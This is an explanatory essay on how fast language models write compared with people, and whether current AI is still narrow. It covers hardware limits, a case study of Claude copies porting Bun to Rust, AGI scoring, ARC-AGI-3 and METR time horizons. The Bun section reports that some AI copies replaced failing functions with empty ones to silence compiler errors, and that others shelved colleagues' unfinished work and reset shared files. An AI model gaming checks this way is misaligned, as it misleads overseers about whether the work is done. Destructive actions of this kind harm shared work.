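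A more basic objection is that these measurements leave out unconscious processing. The eyes alone send in roughly a billion bits a second, and much of this might leave traces in the brain that behavioural tests miss. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges within only about 40 degrees of the possible 180, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Even if it had adapted perfectly, it would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other visual regularities, such as the usual mix of colours, are also much the same across a scene, so a few numbers can describe them.

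This shows that one kind of unconscious learning needs little information, but it doesn't rule out kinds that need more. In an interview with Neith, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister says that fast unconscious processing is possible in principle but that he has seen no evidence for it. The objection is weaker for writing and speaking, because those comparisons are between the output of people and the output of machines.

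People also handle only one demanding task at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. The best comparison is therefore between one person and one copy of a model.

### Why a model reads in parallel but writes in sequence

All the tokens in a user's prompt exist before the model starts reading, so the chip can fetch a block of the model's parameters from memory and apply it to all of them together. But when the model writes, it cannot compute the fifty-first token until software has chosen the fiftieth.

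Language models use chips inefficiently when they write. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again, and it uses each one only briefly, so its arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, requires about 100 times more data per calculation when writing than when reading the prompt.

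An ordinary computer processor has the same problem. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), such a processor can perform about a trillion calculations a second but fetch only about 50 billion bytes a second from main memory, so it needs 20 calculations per byte to stay busy. Writing one token takes only four calculations per byte, even if the developers have compressed each parameter to half a byte.

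The chip also has to read a cache of intermediate results for the earlier tokens. The cache keeps the chip from having to reprocess the whole text at every step, but it grows with the text. Patel and Singh calculate that Llama 3 70B, whose parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, would need another 43 gigabytes of cache for a text of 128,000 tokens. A model therefore tends to write more slowly at the end of a long conversation than at the start.

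### A ceiling for one stream

If fetching parameters takes most of the time, there is a simple upper limit on how fast one copy can write:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters read per token

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can fetch data, and active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. For a mixture-of-experts model with 49 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each, the chip has to read 49 gigabytes per token. A recent data-centre chip such as Nvidia's B200 can fetch about 8 terabytes, or 8,000 gigabytes, a second. Dividing 8,000 by 49 gives about 163 tokens a second, or some 7,300 words a minute, which is 60 times as fast as the advanced typist.

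The advantage depends on the hardware. On an ordinary processor that fetches 50 gigabytes a second, the same model could write only about one token a second, less than half the typist's speed, even if the computer had enough memory to hold it.

The formula leaves out the cache, the arithmetic, the time to read the prompt, and any reasoning before the answer. It also assumes that all the parameters are on one chip, although a large mixture-of-experts model usually needs several. And it assumes that the chip always fetches data at its maximum rate, which real systems do not achieve.

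Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, with one stream of text at a time. With one model and a short context, the relatively slow L4 reached 81% of its ceiling, while the H100, which has 11 times the bandwidth, reached only 27% of its own.

Chen attributes the shortfall to the time the computer takes to start the many small calculations behind each token. Faster memory doesn't shorten this delay, so it takes up a larger share of the time on a fast chip. When Chen recorded the whole sequence of calculations and replayed it with a single command, the H100 ran 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the gap unexplained, because the gain would raise the H100 only to about a third of its ceiling.

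Chen used general-purpose software, and companies that serve models to the public usually tune theirs more carefully. Even at 27% of its ceiling, the model in the example would write 44 tokens a second, about 16 times the typist's rate. *LazyWeights* (2026) reports that its software used 40% to 64% of the available bandwidth on a small Nvidia computer meant for robots and other devices.

### Ways to write faster

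Batching raises the throughput of many copies. Once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can use it for several conversations before fetching the next. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, expresses the time per token in the simplest case as the larger of two quantities:

time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

To write one token in each of b conversations, a chip needs Np/B seconds to fetch the model's parameters and 2Nb/C seconds to do the arithmetic, where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second and C the number of calculations the chip can do each second. Adding conversations doesn't slow the others until the two times are equal, at b = pC/(2B). For an H100 with two bytes per parameter, that is about 295 conversations. A model with 8 billion parameters could then write about 210 tokens a second in each conversation,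 or 62,000 in all.

The caches for 295 conversations of about 4,000 tokens each would not fit in an H100's memory. By Patel and Singh's figures, each cache takes up 537 megabytes with Llama 3 8B, so 295 of them would need 158 gigabytes, about twice what the chip holds. Practical batches are smaller, but they still produce far more text per chip than one conversation could.

A provider can speed up a single stream, which batching doesn't do, by dividing the model's parameters among several chips so that each fetches only its share. The chips then have to combine their results several times in each layer of the network, and this takes longer as their number grows. By Erdil's approximate formula, a single H100 would generate about 24 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, if the model fit in its memory. The rate peaks at roughly 236 tokens a second with about 26 chips. With 100 chips,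 it falls to about 160, because the added communication takes more time than the extra chips save. Running at the highest speed also uses about three times as much chip time per token as the most efficient arrangement.

Erdil calls this version of the model crude, but it roughly matches real speeds measured in 2024. Excluding Groq, which designs its own chips, the fastest service that year ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second and Llama 3 8B at about 400.

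Compressing the parameters also speeds up writing because the chip has fewer bytes to fetch. In theory, going from 16 bits per parameter to four makes writing four times as fast. On the L4, Chen got a 3.6-times speedup with the best software, but only 1.4 times and 1.05 times with two other methods.

Another technique uses a small model to draft the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all together, much as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of acceptance, a draft of four yields about 3.4 tokens on average for each pass of the large model. The checking rule can be designed to preserve the quality of the text. The speedup is largest for predictable text, such as routine code, and shrinks when the small model often guesses wrong.

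Groq and Cerebras address the memory problem with specialised chips that keep parameters in very fast memory beside the arithmetic units. This memory takes up a lot of space, so a large model may need many chips. *LIMINAL* (2025) calculates that Llama 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, could write at most about 750 tokens a second for each user on systems with the fast external memory of the time. Memory four times as fast, or designs that keep everything on the chip, would raise the limit to between 1,500 and 2,800.

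A text diffusion model starts with a block of blank or random tokens and revises the whole block over several rounds, instead of writing strictly from left to right. If it needs ten rounds for a block of 100 tokens, it makes ten passes instead of 100. Each pass involves more arithmetic, but the chip has arithmetic capacity to spare. Too few rounds can produce words that don't fit together, since the model chooses many of them at once.

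| Writer | Tokens a second | Words a minute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced typist | 2.7 | 120 | measured |
| Speaker giving a talk | 3.6 | 160 | recommended pace |
| 49 billion active parameters, ordinary processor | 1 | 46 | calculated ceiling |
| 49 billion active parameters, 8 terabytes a second | 163 | 7,300 | calculated ceiling |
| Llama 3 70B, fastest service without Groq's chips | 150 | 6,800 | measured in 2024 |
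| Llama 3 8B, fastest service without Groq's chips | 400 | 18,000 | measured in 2024 |
| Llama 405B, external memory of 2025 | 750 | 34,000 | calculated limit |
| Llama 405B, faster or on-chip memory | 1,500 to 2,800 | 68,000 to 126,000 | calculated limit |

The measured speeds are two years old and the models are small by current standards, so the table shows roughly how large the gap is, not what companies offer now. Even the slowest data-centre speed is more than 50 times the typist's.

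### Why clock speed is not thinking speed

A chip's clock ticks about ten million times as often as a neuron can fire. Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024) argues against concluding from this, as people sometimes do, that machines think millions of times faster.

A clock tick is far too short for any useful step of thought. On Nvidia's A100, even a tiny matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A large language model needs perhaps 200 of these in a row for each token, so each token would take 20 milliseconds and the model would write 50 tokens a second.

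Services exceeded that limit the same year, reaching 150 tokens a second with a large model. The estimate assumed that the chips would be kept busy, but a provider can generate text faster by splitting each multiplication among more chips and accepting some idle time. The argument about clock speed still holds, though. A language model writes tens or hundreds of times faster than a typist, not millions.

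Erdil goes further and denies that models think faster than people in any meaningful sense, citing an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. That would be enough to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But this compares hardware capacity, and output speed matters more to someone who needs a page written, which a person cannot do in a second.

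How much faster machines are also depends on the task. One commenter on the post estimates that their lead is ten orders of magnitude or more for multiplying integers, but only about 1.3, or a factor of 20, for writing text. Larger models with more layers tend to take longer to produce each token, so a developer can often gain speed by accepting worse answers. A comparison of speed should therefore state the quality of the work. Another commenter points out that in 1997 Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to match the world chess champion in real time, while programs on ordinary computers would have needed far longer for each move.

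### Where machines are slow

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and users may see little or none of it. At 163 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about a minute. That is very quick for a hard mathematics problem, but a person who knows whether a shop is open on Sundays will answer that question much sooner.

Reacting to sights and sounds leaves even less time. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) orders decisions by speed, from choosing which projects to pursue at work, to choosing lunch, to swerving to avoid an accident. In laboratory tests, people press the right key for a flashing lamp within a few hundred milliseconds. At the best rates Chen measured, a model with about 7 billion parameters takes 12 to 17 milliseconds per token, so a ten-token command to a robot takes 120 to 170 milliseconds. The robot also has to process the camera image beforehand and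 move its motors afterwards, so its total reaction time could be similar to a person's. If the model wrote even 200 tokens of reasoning first, the robot would react two to three seconds late.

Simpler machines can react much faster. An airbag controller determines within a few hundredths of a second whether to deploy the airbag, without a language model. Robot designers can use a small, fast program to control balance and movement, and a large model to make plans.

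Models are slow at using a screen for a different reason. Usually, software takes a screenshot, the model examines it and writes a command, and the software clicks or types. Then the page has to load before the next screenshot. If each round takes five seconds, a form that needs 20 actions takes 100 seconds, and a practised person might well be faster. The model can avoid most of the delay if the website accepts requests from other programs, because it can then send all the information at once.

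Some steps in a project take just as long when a machine does the work. A test that takes an hour to run still takes an hour if a machine wrote the code, and cells in a dish grow no faster if a machine runs the experiment. These steps limit how much time faster writing can save on the whole project.

### Sixty-four copies at work

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to move all 535,496 lines of the program Bun, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Bun, which Sumner created, is widely used for running and building software written in JavaScript. Zig programmers have to manage much of the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had repeatedly caused crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run.

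Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from one language to the other, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tested the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and a fourth made corrections. Sumner ran about 50 workflows of this kind over the 11 days. At the busiest times, four ran at once with 16 copies in each, or about 64 copies in total.

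At first, the copies interfered with one another. Within two minutes, one had temporarily shelved unfinished work that others needed, and another had reset the shared files. Sumner banned the commands responsible and gave each workflow its own directory. After that, the copies wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner had also forgotten to raise the speed limit on the computer's disk, so one slow search could freeze everything for minutes.

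None of the new code worked yet. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that fixing the errors the Rust compiler reported took roughly 12 hours. Sumner counted about 16,000 of these errors. Some copies tried to get rid of them by replacing the affected functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewers to reject long comments that made excuses for workarounds.

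Most of the remaining time went on testing, which took longer than writing the code. Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could check the new version. Some tests took more than a minute, and others used up the machine's network connections or read and wrote gigabytes of data. The computer ran out of disk space and crashed several times. In the first full run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 were still failing, and it took about four more days for every test to pass on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

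The copies produced 690 million tokens in 11 days, at a cost of around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. That is about 730 tokens a second, as much as some 270 advanced typists working without a break. Each of the 64 copies averaged only about 11 tokens a second, roughly four times a typist's rate. A copy was somewhat faster than this while it was running, because not all 64 ran the whole time. Still, most of the project's speed came from having many copies that worked day and night.

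Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the project by hand, roughly 33 times as long as the 11 days it took. He adds that his team would never have attempted it that way. For most of those 11 days, he watched the workflows himself, read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong.

The new version introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from finished programs, so a feature worked during development but failed for users. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes.

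Almost all of this comes from Sumner's own account. He works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in the result. He also used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which outsiders could not test at the time. Willison (2026) searched the installed program of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun. This independently confirms that Anthropic shipped the port, but it is not evidence about the cost, the hours of supervision or what engineers would have needed.

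The task was also well suited to this way of working because it started with three advantages that few large projects have together: the old program specified exactly what the new one should do, the files could be translated separately, and the tests contained over a million individual checks.

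## Whether today's systems are still narrow

The copies of Claude that translated Bun could plan, write, review and repair code, so "narrow" is a poor description of the range of tasks they can attempt. But the model's parameters did not change during the 11 days of work. What the copies learned was kept only in the code and in written instructions, which a new copy would have to read before continuing. Much of the dispute over whether such systems are still narrow is about how much a gap like this should matter when other abilities far exceed any person's.

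### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's mental skills. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI under this definition.

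| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Lasting storage of new information | 0 | 0 |
| Recall of stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On recall, GPT-5 earned four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently and none of the four for avoiding invented facts. Speed was scored on ten tests worth one point each. GPT-5 passed the three on reading, writing and simple arithmetic but earned nothing on the other seven, many of which required it to react quickly to images or sounds or to move a pointer.

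Every score is capped at the level of a well-educated adult. A model may store thousands of times more than one person remembers, but it can't get more than 10 points for knowledge. Writing 60 times as fast as a typist gets a single point. The profile is therefore useful for finding what a machine lacks, but it can't show how far a machine exceeds people. A total of 57 also doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% as capable as an ordinary graduate, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve 100 for someone who has mastered everything in the tests.

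*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the method on other grounds. The theory supplies the list of abilities, but the designers still choose the weights, the machine versions of the tests, and the memory and tools that a model may use. A test also may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. For example, a person who repeats a list of digits has to remember them, while a language model has the list in its context window.

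Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, but the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still showed only the two original profiles in August 2026. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 scores. Evidence about more recent systems has to come from other tests, which cover only some of the ten abilities.

### How the choice of average matters

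Adding up the scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 points but zero for long-term memory storage would still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the individual scores along with the total.

Another approach is to use an average that penalises imbalance. If each score s is a fraction of the 10 points available, a general formula for the average is:

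Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. Lower values of p give the weakest scores more influence, so GPT-5 gets 49% with p = ½. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. Because GPT-5 scored zero for storage, its result is then zero, and it stays at zero for every negative p. One proposal averages Mₚ over all p from −1 to 1, and its published results are about 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

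That low figure depends heavily on a single zero. *A minimal dynamical model* notes that older versions of the theory treated storage and retrieval as one ability. If the designers had merged them, GPT-5 would have scored 2 out of 10 for the combined ability. Its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 61%, but the average that penalises imbalance would rise from about 24% to about 54%. The penalty makes sense if no other ability can replace lasting storage, but less sense if the zero results from how psychologists happen to divide up memory.

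### Games without instructions

GPT-5 lost three points on reasoning, two of them on working out hidden rules and one on adapting to feedback. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, concentrates on these skills. It puts the player in a turn-based game without explaining the rules or the goal. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

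A system's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs compared with the second-best of ten first-time human players. If that player needed h actions and the system needs a, the system scores (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1. A system that needs twice as many actions as the player scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The time between actions doesn't affect the score, but every action counts, so a fast machine can't score well by trying everything.

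No leading model reached 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, while the April revision of ARC Prize's paper put it at 0.50%. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and the models' reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Some abandoned a correct idea, and others held on to a wrong one.

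The scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on 3 September. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra had 70.3%, according to Faisal's news report *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

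All the results from September onwards come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an open problem in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on these puzzles. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older text instead of cutting it off, the model scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A threefold gain to 38.3% implies that OpenAI's own baseline was higher than the official 7.8%.

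The Standard harness used for Astra carries forward only the notes that a model selects. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves its reasoning from move to move, and the score rose to 99.9%. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software for the higher score. This is only partly fair, since the adapter preserves reasoning that the model produced. People also remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the adapter is arguably better for comparing Astra with people, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

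François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software written for the benchmark. This rule makes sense because Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Practice may explain some of the progress too. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is too large to dismiss, but it may overstate how well these models handle kinds of games they weren't prepared for.

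ARC Prize did not call Astra general. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and regards its games as a limited test in closed environments.

### Learning that lasts

Neither harness changed Astra's parameters, so nothing it worked out during a game became lasting knowledge. GPT-5 scored 0 on the ability to form such knowledge. The tests for this ability are everyday tasks, such as recalling the name of someone the user introduced yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. A system with continual learning would later apply what it had learned without a reminder, and would retain it while learning other things.

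Developers can put the whole history of a project into the context window instead, which may be enough for a day's work. But a person reading eight hours a day at 230 words a minute would read about 740,000 tokens in a five-day week. At the rate given earlier for Llama 3 70B, the cache for that much text would take about 250 gigabytes, more than the model itself. Newer designs store the cache more compactly. Hendrycks and colleagues add that so much material can overload the mechanism a model uses to pick out what is relevant.

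Saved notes take less computing power and can cover years. They work well for facts and preferences, but much of what people learn from experience is hard to write down. An accountant who has closed the books fifty times notices when a figure looks wrong, and a list of the steps does not give a newcomer the same judgement.

A lasting skill of this kind would probably require changes to the parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small set of parameters that the system adjusts continually as it works. But a network trained on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Deployed models still lack continual learning, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people and AI, and *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026, August version).

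In 2026, models improved most clearly at carrying information forward within one task. Much of this progress came from preserving their reasoning and keeping better records. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize for papers in that year's ARC competition by giving a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. These methods help a great deal with tasks that last hours, but a month later the model is no better at its job unless someone retrains it or it rereads its notes.

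### Why abilities are so uneven

Researchers often call this mixture of strengths and weaknesses "jagged" intelligence. This unevenness also appears within a single ability, where a model may answer one question correctly and then get a similar one wrong with equal confidence. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as a problem of information, in which users may know how good a model is on average but not how good it is at the task in front of them.

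Gans places all possible tasks along a line. The model knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Correct answers vary randomly along the line, so the expected squared error for a task x between two known points a and b is:

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, and it grows with the length of the gap. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If the gaps between pylons alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance over the long gaps, so the average gap under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If gaps of more than 6 metres are unsafe, the 5-metre average makes the bridge look safer than it is.

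Doubling the number of pylons would cut the gaps to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge would now be safe, but the longer gaps would still make up 80% of its length. Similarly, larger models can become reliable enough for more uses while remaining just as uneven. Users who know which tasks a model does reliably can benefit sooner, by using it only for those.

This is a theory, and Gans's example assumes that requests are spread evenly along the line. In practice, both requests and training data concentrate on common subjects, so many users may run into the weak spots less often than the example implies. The theory also explains errors between familiar points better than it explains why a whole ability, such as lasting storage, is missing.

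Mineault and colleagues look for the cause in the training data. Developers train models on records of what people write and do, which rarely include the thinking behind it, such as noticing a mistake and changing course. In their main example, Mineault and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for a web application with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included impossible positions, such as Black being in check on White's turn. The programs had loaded chess software that could have detected the problem. A novice programmer might have struggled to write the code but would have checked that the puzzles worked.

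The researchers expected newer models to fix this particular failure, but their point is more general. They also found that the tests accompanying the release of three leading models in late 2025 seldom measured self-monitoring, flexibility or social understanding. This supports the claim that developers neglect these abilities, but it doesn't show that missing data causes the failures. Mineault and colleagues propose to test whether it does by training models on records of how people think, including eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity.

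*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, October 2026) shows on a very small scale how a system can learn only part of a skill. Tsiokos trained small neural networks on a game with a series of boards. Each board has five slots, and four numbers fall into them. A hidden switch turns on if the numbers in slot 1 add up to 2 or more, turns off if they add up to 1 or less, and stays as it was if the total is in between. The switch affects whether the next board is likely to have a high or a low total in slot 1, and the network has to predict the probabilities. To do this well, it needs to know the total in slot 1 and remember the state of the switch, but it doesn't need the other four totals.

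Tsiokos then tested what the networks had learned about the totals. A simple classifier could read the total for slot 1 from a network's internal state 97% to 98% of the time, but the other totals only 5% to 10% of the time. The networks' predictions were almost perfect on average, but on specially constructed sequences the worst predictions put about a quarter of the probability on wrong outcomes. Misread boards were concentrated near the cutoffs of 1 and 2, where a small error in the total changes the answer.

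Training the networks directly on the totals made the totals nearly, but not exactly, right. Networks given the exact totals in one format misread between zero and two of 24,435 boards, but in another format they misread between 10 and 317. One further training step on the prediction task damaged totals that had been exact, a small example of forgetting. If large models behave the same way, training them on the thinking behind an answer, as Mineault and colleagues suggest, would help but leave some gaps. But the study has one author and used tiny networks, some of the failures remain unexplained, and nobody has tested whether the result holds for language models.

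### Long tasks and household chores

Small errors matter more in long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a task of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this effect with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. Task length is the time that skilled people need for the task, which is usually programming or research engineering.

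According to Mineault and colleagues, the 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a factor of 240. METR gave the Mythos figure as "at least 16 hours" and considers its current tasks too short to measure longer horizons reliably. Margondai and colleagues cite a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, but METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put it at 89 days for the period since 2024.

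For models since GPT-4, the 80% horizon has been about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which would make it roughly three hours for Mythos Preview. One task in five still fails at that length. A business that wants to leave a system unsupervised may need a 99% success rate, and the horizon for that is even shorter and far less certain.

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon also indicates how the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk were the same in every minute, the ratio would be 0.32 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). It is about 0.2 for recent models and 0.04 for people. A ratio below 0.32 means that the risk falls as the work goes on, so more of the very long tasks succeed. On a standard survival curve (a Weibull curve), a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon would succeed 0.1% of the time at a constant risk, 3% of the time with the models' ratio and 21% with the human one.

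Mineault and colleagues attribute the human pattern to people's ability to notice and correct their own mistakes. Differences in skill could also produce it, because the people least suited to a task drop out early and the rest look increasingly reliable. It is clearer that the ratio for models has hardly changed since GPT-4. Their horizons grew because they made fewer errors per step, not because they recovered from errors more like people do.

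Today's systems are further behind in physical work. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills, so a system could score 100 in their profile without being able to load a dishwasher.

### The dispute over generality

By the definitions used so far, current language models have a wide range of abilities, but their advantage over people is still narrow because an ordinary adult is better at learning on the job. Most of the disagreement is about how much that matters.

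Hendrycks and colleagues think the lack of lasting storage in the model itself matters a great deal. They compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part. They argue that long context windows and external search only hide the weakness and give a misleading impression of generality. They would have to reconsider if a system that relied on notes and search did as well as experienced employees over months of varied work. That would suggest that lasting storage in the model is one way to retain information rather than a core requirement.

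Others hold that general intelligence has already arrived. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) names Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2026) as examples, but disagrees with them. There is a reasonable case that it has arrived. One model can now write contracts and computer programs, and learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to hold a job, but nobody would call their intelligence narrow if they could still reason and converse about any subject.

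The results on new tests are harder to reconcile with this view. When ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, came out in 2025, leading models scored under 5%, while people succeeded in 62% of their attempts. Claude Opus 5 later scored 90.4%, but by then ARC-AGI-3 had come out and models had again started with scores near zero. A system that is already general should not need a new generation of training for each new kind of puzzle. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. A high score at the first attempt would support the claim that current systems are general enough, while scores near zero on tasks that people can do would count against it.

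A third group rejects the question. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay written before the current language models, Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale. Squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which people cannot do, but this doesn't place them above or below us. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He predicts that no one machine will beat an average person at everything. None has yet, but language models have made that prediction less secure. ASCII.jp reports that Astra outscored earlier models in software development and did very well in mathematics and computer security, fields that might have needed separate systems.

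Goldfeder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and their colleagues argue, much like Yampolskiy, that people are specialists too. They say Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other people are worse, and ordinary computers beat him easily. They propose replacing generality with adaptability, measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how many it can learn. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The reply is that no brain has enough of any of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

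That reply is correct about all possible problems, but most of those have no pattern to learn, and few people have them in mind when they call someone's intelligence general. Adaptability is close to ARC Prize's definition of AGI, so part of this disagreement is about definitions. By either standard, today's models are still poor learners in terms of how much text they train on. Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to Margondai and colleagues, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The case for specialisation would weaken if one general model kept beating specialised systems in their own fields at the same cost.

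In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept the idea of general intelligence but deny that a single number can measure it. They define it as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and see no principled way to weight all those goals and environments. For example, the same GPT-5 test results can give an overall score of 57%, 24% or 0%, depending on the formula. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman insight and silly mistakes in the same field. A mistake on an impossible chess puzzle or a high score on an IQ test is therefore weak evidence about whether a system has general intelligence.

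Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that provide some evidence against Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view. In these studies, many different abilities of AI systems rose together with the computing power used to train them, as if one underlying quantity were growing. But GPT-5 beat GPT-4 in seven of the ten abilities and made no progress in the other three, including lasting storage. The evidence against Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view would be stronger if a single score could predict how well a system did at kinds of task it had never encountered.

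## Whether speed and memory can make up for weaker reasoning

Someone who needs a problem solved may not care whether the machine that solves it has general intelligence. A machine that reasons worse than a mathematician could still solve the mathematician's problem if it can try 300 approaches overnight and recognise one that works. Its success depends on how likely each attempt is to work and how reliably it can check the results.

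### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on tasks that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence, according to Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a typical human mind and much more intelligent. It can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

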